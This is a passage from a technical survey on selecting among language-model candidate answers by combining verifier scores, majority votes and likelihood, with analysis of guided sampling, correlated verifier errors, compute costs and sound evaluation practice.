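| Beam search with vote | 60.7%, 12.6 | 61.1%, 15.3 | 66.8%, 11.6 | 52.3%, 20.6 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 57.5%, 15.0 | 56.5%, 15.9 | 69.1%, 16.3 | 49.5%, 12.8 |
| Verifier-guided, $\alpha = 1$ | 59.5%, 10.1 | 60.8%, 28.7 | 70.3%, 18.8 | 53.7%, 10.9 |
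| Verifier-guided, $\alpha = 10$ | 63.1%, 15.2 | 62.5%, 33.0 | 69.7%, 19.7 | 54.9%, 11.2 |
| Verifier-guided, $\alpha = 20$ | 62.5%, 16.1 | 63.3%, 33.3 | 70.4%, 19.7 | 56.2%, 11.7 |

With Qwen and the large verifier, guided sampling at $\alpha = 1$ matched the weighted vote's accuracy, as expected from their shared target, and generated 31% fewer tokens. It was more accurate only when a higher $\alpha$ gave the verifier's scores more weight. The experiments did not include a weighted vote with its scores raised to the same powers, so part of the 3.7-point lead at $\alpha = 10$ could come from the exponent rather than from guiding the generation. Merging the weighted vote's step scores by their minimum instead of their product alone raised its accuracy to 61.1%.

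The method's lead over the weighted vote also depends on the models. At $\alpha = 10$, the method was 7.2 points ahead with Llama, but it used more than twice as many tokens. It was 0.5 points behind with Gemma and 0.1 points behind with ReProbe. The best $\alpha$ in the table also varies.

Token counts exclude the verifiers' computation. Fadeeva and colleagues estimate that, with Qwen, majority vote takes 45 trillion operations per question, the weighted vote takes 253 trillion, and their method takes 290 trillion at $\alpha = 10$. The last figure assumes that the two 7-billion-parameter verifiers share most of their computation, but the software used in the experiments did not do this. Without sharing, their method would take about 470 trillion operations. ReProbe's small networks avoid most of the verifiers' computation.

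With Qwen at $\alpha = 10$, using step correctness alone scored 61.8%, the prospect alone 62.4% and both together 63.1%. Beam search with both signals and a final vote scored 60.8%, so random acceptance added 2.3 points with the same verifiers. On the 100 olympiad problems, guided sampling at $\alpha = 5$ kept a diversity of 0.44 and produced at least one correct candidate for 52 problems, compared with 46 for ordinary sampling. Guidance therefore raised the maximum score of any later selection method, but by only six problems.

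### How far the guarantee reaches

If the weights are exact, every accepted step follows the next-step rule exactly. Only the fallback in step 4 introduces an error. Write $Z$ for the average acceptance probability at a given point. The software reaches the fallback with probability $(1-Z)^C$, and Fadeeva and colleagues prove that the distance between the method's next-step distribution and the ideal one is at most

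$$B\,\frac{(1-Z)^C}{C},$$

where $B$ does not depend on $C$.

With Qwen, they measured the fallback at 46% of steps at $\alpha = 1$, although they describe it as "relatively infrequent". Only about half of the steps were therefore sampled exactly. Rates at $\alpha = 1$ ranged from 11% on MATH to 64% on CommonsenseQA. A CommonsenseQA candidate has about ten steps, so nearly every one probably includes at least one fallback. At $\alpha = 10$, Qwen's most accurate setting, the fallback rate was 67%. The fallback still favours highly rated steps, but it chooses among only five proposals, and the bound gives no numerical value for $B$.

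Above $\alpha = 1$, the weights are not exact even with perfect verifiers. The exact rule raises each continuation's score to the power $\alpha$ and then averages, whereas the method averages the scores first and then raises the result to that power. Suppose half of one step's continuations score 1 and half score 0, while every continuation of another step scores 0.5. Both steps average 0.5, so the method scores them equally. At $\alpha = 10$, the exact rule scores the first step 512 times higher. The theorem assumes that the two calculations give the same result, so it does not cover the settings that produced the best results in the table.

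Real verifiers add their own errors, which a high $\alpha$ magnifies. If the logarithm of a candidate's score is off by at most $\delta$, the target distribution moves by at most $\tanh(\alpha\delta/2)$ on a scale from 0 to 1. For $\delta = 0.1$, this bound is 0.05 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.46 at $\alpha = 10$.

Errors in the estimated prospect can also accumulate from step to step. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which the two acceptable next letters, a and b, should be equally likely, but the verifier overrates every text ending in a by a small factor. If that factor is 10%, a text of 400 letters contains about 210 a's on average instead of 200, a shift of roughly one standard deviation. The distance from the target distribution grows with the square root of the length until it levels off. The candidates in Fadeeva and colleagues'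 experiments averaged 3 to 11 steps with Qwen, so the effect may be modest there, but it can grow larger in longer reasoning.

To remedy this, Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm randomly adds a step to an unfinished text or deletes its last step, with probabilities set by the generator and the verifier. In the long run, it returns complete texts in exactly the target proportions if the scores of complete texts are right, even if those of unfinished texts are wrong. It sampled more accurately than simpler methods on tasks such as writing balanced brackets and Python test cases, but the experiments did not include choosing answers to mathematics questions.

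## When the combination does not help

A signal that is useful on its own may add nothing to a better one. Unsuitable weights make the choice worse, as in some of Kuang and colleagues' tests, where the raw weighted vote did worse than best-of-32. The outcome depends on how strong each signal is and how often both favour the same wrong candidates.

### A model of two signals

Suppose every candidate has two scores, such as a verifier score and a length-normalised likelihood, each scaled to have standard deviation 1 among correct candidates and also among incorrect ones. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the gaps between the average scores of correct and incorrect candidates for the same question, and let $r$ be the correlation between the two scores within each group. If the scores are normally distributed within each group, a score with gap $d$ ranks a random correct candidate above a random incorrect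 one with probability $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

A weighted sum of the two scores separates the groups best when the weights are proportional to

$$w_1 = d_1 - r\,d_2, \qquad w_2 = d_2 - r\,d_1.$$

The squared gap of this sum, measured in its own standard deviations, is

$$D^2 = \frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 2r\,d_1 d_2}{1 - r^2}.$$

If the correlation $r$ equals $d_2/d_1$, the weaker signal's best weight is zero and $D$ equals $d_1$, so the combination is no better than the stronger signal alone. At higher correlations, the weaker signal's best weight is negative.

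With $d_1 = 1.5$ and $d_2 = 0.9$, the first signal alone ranks a correct candidate above an incorrect one 85.6% of the time, and the second alone does so 73.8% of the time. The table shows the results of combining them.

| Correlation $r$ | Best weight on the weaker signal (stronger = 1) | Best combination | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.76 | 92.8% | 92.4% |
| 0 | 0.60 | 89.2% | 88.5% |
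| 0.3 | 0.37 | 86.7% | 85.4% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 85.6% | 82.9% |
| 0.8 | −0.38 | 86.8% | 81.4% |

Weighting the two scores equally beats using the stronger one alone only if their correlation is below 0.28. Adding two standardised scores without checking their correlation can therefore easily give worse results than the stronger score alone.

The negative weight in the last row removes variation that the two scores share, as do some of the negative weights in the sharpened logarithmic opinion pool. This is hard to exploit in practice because the weight depends on an estimated correlation. If the true correlation were 0.3, the weights from the last row would rank candidates correctly only 80.3% of the time.

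A signal can also receive a negative weight because it tends to be higher for wrong answers. *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (2025) measured Llama-3.1-8B's log-probability over the last tokens of its answers. Higher values were associated with correct answers on four mathematics datasets but with errors on another dataset.

### Errors that both signals share

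The relevant correlation is between candidates for the same question. Most studies instead pool questions of varying difficulty, which inflates the correlation, but their results still suggest that language models' errors are far from independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between accurate models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges. If every pair had that correlation, averaging ten verdicts would be about as reliable as averaging $10/(1 + 9 \times 0.21) \approx 3.5$ independent ones. In this study, judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider, so choosing a verifier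 from another company may not be enough to avoid shared errors.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It compared the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found an average overlap of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. The right baseline for these figures is the overlap expected by chance. If overlap means the shared fraction of two verifiers' combined errors, verifiers that independently err on 10% of items would overlap by about 5%, and those that err on 30% would overlap by about 18%.

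Using a different kind of model doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper specialised judge, so passing cases from one to the other gained little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that methods that estimate accuracy from agreement between models, instead of from labels, typically assume independent errors and fail when models make the same mistakes.

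Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured the effect on selection directly. They studied 37 models on nine benchmarks, with models serving as both generators and verifiers. Their measure, *verifier gain*, is the accuracy of the candidates that the verifier accepts minus the accuracy of all candidates. If the generator is right with probability $q$, and the verifier accepts correct candidates with probability $t$ and incorrect ones with probability $f$, then

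$$\text{gain} = \frac{q\,t}{q\,t + (1-q)\,f} - q.$$

For $q = 0.6$ and $t = 0.9$, the gain is 22 points if $f = 0.3$, 9 points if $f = 0.6$, and zero if the verifier accepts wrong candidates as often as right ones. More samples cannot make up for a high $f$. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that the success rate of a system that returns an accepted candidate is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate, multiplied by the accuracy of the candidates it accepts. Sampling more raises only the chance of acceptance.

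The gain was largest when the generator and verifier came from different model families, smaller within a family, and smallest when a model checked its own answers. It also fell as the two models' solutions became more similar. More accurate models were more likely to approve wrong candidates generated by themselves or by models in the same family. A strong verifier can therefore be a poor choice for checking a generator that resembles it.

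### Judgements that depend on test results

Verilog is a language for describing digital circuits. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation*, chose among ten candidate programs using two signals, the share of automatically generated tests that a program passed and the verdicts of a 4-billion-parameter judge that read the code. They grouped programs with identical test results and gave each group the score

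$$0.6 \times \text{pass rate} + 0.4 \times \text{highest judge score in the group}.$$

They also tried showing the judge the test results before it gave its verdict. The table gives averages over nine generators.

| Method | VerilogEval-v2 | ResBench |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy candidate | 54.0% | 53.2% |
| Tests alone | 58.0% | 62.5% |
| Judge alone | 62.8% | 63.1% |
| Judge shown the test results | 60.6% | 63.7% |
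| Separate signals, then combined | 65.1% | 68.3% |
| pass@10 | 71.3% | 77.8% |

For every generator on both benchmarks, combining separate signals worked better than showing the judge the test results. On VerilogEval-v2, the judge did worse with the test results than without them. Yang and colleagues found that it tended to approve programs that passed the tests and reject programs that failed, but nearly half of the correct programs failed those tests.

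A theorem in the paper partly supports this. If a judge revises its verdict in light of the test results, the revised verdict and the results together contain no more information about correctness than the original verdict and the results. The theorem doesn't imply that accuracy must fall, and it doesn't cover a judge that uses the results separately.

LEVER's verifier, by contrast, did better when its input included execution results. Training probably explains the difference. Ni and colleagues trained their verifier with execution results in the input, so it could learn how much weight to give them. Yang and colleagues changed only the prompt of a judge that had never been trained on such results.

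On Verilog, the tests and the judge shared errors, but not enough to cancel the benefit of combining them. VerilogEval-v2 yielded 533 pools with both correct and incorrect programs. The tests alone picked a wrong program in 38.1% of these pools, and the judge alone did so in 24.8%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9.4% of pools, but both were wrong in 16.1%. Some of this excess comes from problems that are hard for both.

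The tests helped mainly when they distinguished between candidates. When every program for a problem got the same test results, the combination scored 79.4% and the judge alone scored 78.5%. When the results differed, the scores were 43.7% and 40.3%. With GPT-5, the strongest generator, the combination scored 84.0% on VerilogEval-v2, below the 85.9% from a single greedy candidate.

Likelihood was a poor signal for choosing among Verilog candidates. For the six generators that provide probabilities, picking the candidate with the highest length-normalized likelihood scored 35.5% on VerilogEval-v2. Adding the likelihood of the problem given the code, as in coder-reviewer reranking, scored 35.4%. The paper compares these figures with a 54.0% average for greedy candidates, but that average includes three stronger generators that provide no probabilities. The greedy average for the same six generators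 is 41.8%. Sampling the ranked candidates at a high temperature may explain part of the remaining gap.

### When the majority is already right

The gain of the Countdown verifier described earlier came from questions where correct candidates were in the minority. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* breaks down its GSM8K results in the same way. Its verifier is trained to reconstruct the generator's reasoning from the question and the answer. A candidate's score is the length-normalised likelihood of its reasoning under the verifier, so a candidate scores well if its reasoning fits its answer. Each pool has 32 candidates, at least one correct and at least one incorrect.

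| Questions | Number | Verifier | Majority vote | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, correct minority | 1,387 | 92.9% | 38.8% | 19.6% |
| Countdown, correct majority | 2,096 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 81.6% |
| GSM8K, correct minority | 141 | 38.3% | 19.3% | 21.7% |
| GSM8K, correct majority | 331 | 92.7% | 99.7% | 84.8% |

On GSM8K, switching from voting to the verifier gains about 27 questions in the third row and loses about 23 in the fourth. The verifier scores 76.5% overall and voting scores 75.4%, a difference within noise. At these rates, the verifier beats voting only if the correct answer is in the minority on more than 27% of the mixed questions, and here it was in the minority on 30%.

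A combination has the most room to help here. A rule that used the verifier on minority questions and the vote on majority questions would score about 81%. No rule can sort the questions perfectly without the answer key, but gates and fitted weights are meant to approximate that sorting. On Countdown, the same ideal rule would do no better than the verifier alone, because the verifier is already at least as good as the vote on both kinds of question.

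The generator's likelihood was a weak alternative. Choosing the most likely candidate scored 75.7% on Countdown, and on GSM8K it scored 63.1%, slightly below the 63.8% from a random pick. The experiment did not include a weighted vote, so the gain from combining is an estimate.

### Selecting or solving

A capable verifier can answer the question itself. When it beats the vote, the improvement may come from this ability rather than from skill at judging candidates. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates the two by running the verifier with and without the candidates. The difference in accuracy is the *Selection Increment*.

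The questions are multiple-choice and about videos. Qwen3.5-27B generated eight candidates for each question, and the verifier then chose an option based on frames from the video. On the Video-Holmes benchmark, pass@1 was 55.6%, majority vote scored 58.9%, and pass@8 was 78.8%.

| Verifier | Accuracy without candidates | Selection Increment | Margin over majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B (same model as the generator) | 27.7% | +28.7 | about 0 |
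| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | +19.3 | −7.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | +7.9 | +3.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4% | +2.5 | +2.8 |

A large increment does not mean that a verifier judges candidates well. Phi-3.5-Vision gained 19.3 points from seeing the candidates, yet its 51.8% accuracy was below pass@1, so picking a candidate at random would have done better. Any weak verifier can improve on its own answers by copying a stronger generator's. In the first row, the same model averaged 55.6% as the generator but only 27.7% when it answered as the verifier, so part of its increment probably comes from an artificially low baseline.

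On TempCompass, which tests understanding of events over time, the vote scored 79.2% and Muse scored 87.2% when selecting among the candidates. Muse scored about one point higher when it answered without them, so generating eight candidates with another model and then judging them took more computation and gave slightly worse results. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4 points higher than the vote when selecting, but only 1.2 points higher than when it answered without the candidates.

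No verifier beat the vote on pools where the vote scored above about 87%. On VRBench, where the vote scored 91%, the Muse and GPT-5.6 Sol verifiers scored 3.3 and 1.6 points lower. The paper attributes this to saturation and supports the explanation by replacing the TempCompass candidates with ones written by Muse. The vote's score then rose to 87.5%, and the Muse verifier's 7.9-point lead disappeared. But this change also made the generator and verifier the same model, so shared errors could explain the result equally well.

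The combination can also fail when the vote is not saturated. On MLVU-Test, a benchmark of long videos, the vote scored about 73%, and neither strong verifier improved on it significantly. The gap between the vote and pass@8 did not predict success either, since it was larger on MLVU-Test (about 14 points) than on TempCompass (about 11).

The same doubt applies to text. Some of the tournaments above used judges that could solve most of the problems themselves. When the verifier is stronger than the generator, a developer should compare the combination with having the verifier solve the problem itself.

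### When a generator checks itself

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared P(True), a model's check of its own answer, with likelihood on two multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC-Challenge, which contains difficult school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which contains questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Each model scored the options by likelihood, chose one, and then judged whether its choice was true.

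The table shows how often a correct choice got higher confidence than an incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%. For each benchmark, one likelihood column uses the average of the token log-probabilities and the other uses their sum, both converted into probabilities over the options.

| Model | ARC: average | ARC: sum | ARC: self-check | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: sum | TruthfulQA: self-check |
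|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.5% | 75.3% | 88.6% | 59.3% | 74.2% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 55.7% | 69.3% | 76.5% | 61.1% | 63.4% | 54.8% |
| Phi-2 | 54.7% | 69.3% | 75.9% | 59.0% | 65.9% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 51.1% | 53.3% | 46.3% | 61.4% | 57.8% | 49.4% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 48.4% | 53.7% | 52.5% | 56.2% | 50.3% | 36.3% |

The self-check was clearly better than likelihood on ARC-Challenge for three models, but the summed likelihood beat it on TruthfulQA for all five. Phalod suggests this may be because a model can notice a mistake in its reasoning more easily than a false belief, but cautions that the benchmarks differ in other ways.

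TinyLlama's self-check was so misleading on TruthfulQA that reversing it would have given 63.7%, better than either likelihood. Discovering this requires labelled questions, and a weight fitted on ARC-Challenge would have had the wrong sign for TruthfulQA. Prompt wording also mattered, as asking Qwen2.5-1.5B to audit its answer raised the TruthfulQA figure from 54.8% to 62.0%.

These figures don't show which signal is best for choosing among candidates. Each question contributes only one answer per scoring rule, so the comparisons are between answers to different questions. The answers chosen by summed likelihood also sometimes differed from those the self-check evaluated. Phalod did not test the two signals together, and their correlation is unknown.

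Training a model to reason at length may leave fewer errors for a separate self-check to find. Lu and colleagues searched candidates for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They suggest that Qwen3 and DeepSeek have already made many of the corrections that a second check would prompt. Self-verification brought negligible gains for both, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

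### Verification or more candidates

A combination that improves accuracy may still be a poor use of computation, since the same budget could pay for more candidates. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared a majority vote with a verifier that writes out its reasoning. The same base model did both jobs. If the model writes $S$ candidates and checks each one $V$ times, and a check is $\lambda$ times as long as a candidate, the cost in units of one candidate is

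$$C = S\,(1 + \lambda V).$$

With $\lambda = 2$ and 32 checks, each verified candidate takes 65 units of computation, so four take as much as a vote over 260 candidates. The table gives the verifier's computation relative to that of the vote at its best.

| Model and questions | To match the vote | To improve on the vote | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
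| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | almost double |

The vote stopped improving at around 128 candidates for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, so verification was useful only with a large amount of compute. Verification helped most on hard problems, with a relative gain of up to 30% on the most difficult level of MATH. But the test sets had only 128 problems from MATH and 30 from each AIME, so some of the smaller improvements amount to one or two questions.

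Singhi and colleagues also fitted how the best split between candidates and checks changes as the compute budget $C$ grows. The number of candidates should rise as $C^{0.57}$ and the number of checks per candidate as $C^{0.39}$. With ten times the budget, the best split would therefore have about 3.7 times as many candidates and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

These experiments compared a verifier with a vote but did not combine them. The candidate with the highest average verifier score was chosen, regardless of how many others agreed with it. A weighted vote could have used the same scores with no extra compute, so the results probably understate what verification can achieve with a given amount of compute.

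The main reply to Singhi and colleagues is that a verifier does not have to generate text. Montgomery and colleagues' small scorer added only 2% to the computation and still improved the vote. Fine-tuning the verifier also helped in Singhi and colleagues' own tests, cutting the computation needed to reach a given accuracy by a factor of up to 16.

Smaller networks reduce the computation further. Fadeeva and colleagues estimate computation as twice the number of tokens times the total number of parameters in use, so two probes of 19 million parameters each add about 2.5% to the computation of a 1.5-billion-parameter generator. With verifiers this small, slightly worse judgment may be acceptable, but the signal must still be good enough to improve on the vote.

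Another response is to verify first and sample more only when necessary. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) scores two candidates and generates more only if the verifier rates both as wrong. With Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, this reached 77% accuracy with 75% of the tokens majority voting used. The inverse reasoning verifier also helped most when there were few candidates. With about two per GSM8K question, it scored 74.7%, compared with 69.4% for a vote that stops early. With about four, its lead shrank to 0.6 points. Unlike a vote, a verifier can accept the first candidate without waiting for several to agree.

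### Checks for an evaluation

To show that a combination helps, an experiment must measure the accuracy of each signal alone on the same candidates. LEVER does not include the verifier-only result, and Singhi and colleagues do not include the combined one. If the verifier can solve the questions itself, the experiment also needs its accuracy when it answers without seeing the candidates. The scoring must also count only answers that a candidate proposed. In *Selecting or Solving?*, verifiers sometimes returned an option that no candidate had proposed, in up to about 13% of cases for a weak verifier. When the experimenters gave no credit for such answers and corrected for multiple comparisons, the best margin on Video-Holmes was no longer significant.

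The weights need to be tuned on separate questions from those used to test the combination. Unlike a majority vote, a combination may have several settings to tune, such as a weight, a temperature and a way of merging step scores. If ten settings are equally good and their measured accuracies have independent errors of one point, the one that scores highest will look about 1.5 points better than it is. The 1991 speech-recognition experiment illustrates the risk, because its combined system lost its lead on new recordings.

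Results should cover all questions and, separately, those with mixed pools, which contain both right and wrong answers. Every rule scores the same on a pool that is entirely right or entirely wrong, so including those pools makes the differences between rules look smaller. In the inverse reasoning experiment on GSM8K, 472 of the 1,319 test questions had mixed pools. The verifier's lead of 1.1 points on those questions shrinks to 0.4 points over the whole test. Splitting the mixed questions by whether the majority answer is right shows whether a combination corrects wrong majorities or only preserves right ones.

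A comparison at equal computation must count the tokens the verifier reads as well as those it generates. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), the verifier generated as many tokens per problem as about eight ordinary candidates, but counting the tokens it read raised the equivalent to 19 candidates. Even then, token counts are only a rough guide to computation, since reading a token usually takes less time than generating one and a small model uses less computation per token than a large one.

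Finally, the uncertainty in a combination's gain over the vote should be calculated from the questions on which the two disagree. Suppose that, on 500 questions, the combination corrects 20 of the vote's errors and introduces 10. The gain is two points, with a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 4.1, which includes zero. Repeated samples or additional judges do not increase the number of questions. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, up to 28% of the comparisons showed a significant difference when the test treated each judge's vote as independent, but not when it accounted for the dependence between votes on the same item.

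Detecting small gains in ranking takes even more data. For diagnostic tests with continuous scores, *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* calculates that detecting a two-point gain in the chance of ranking a positive case above a negative one takes about 2,800 cases per group if the correlation between the tests is 0.3, and about 900 if it is 0.8. Candidates that answer the same question are not independent cases, so an experiment on language models would need more candidates than these figures suggest.
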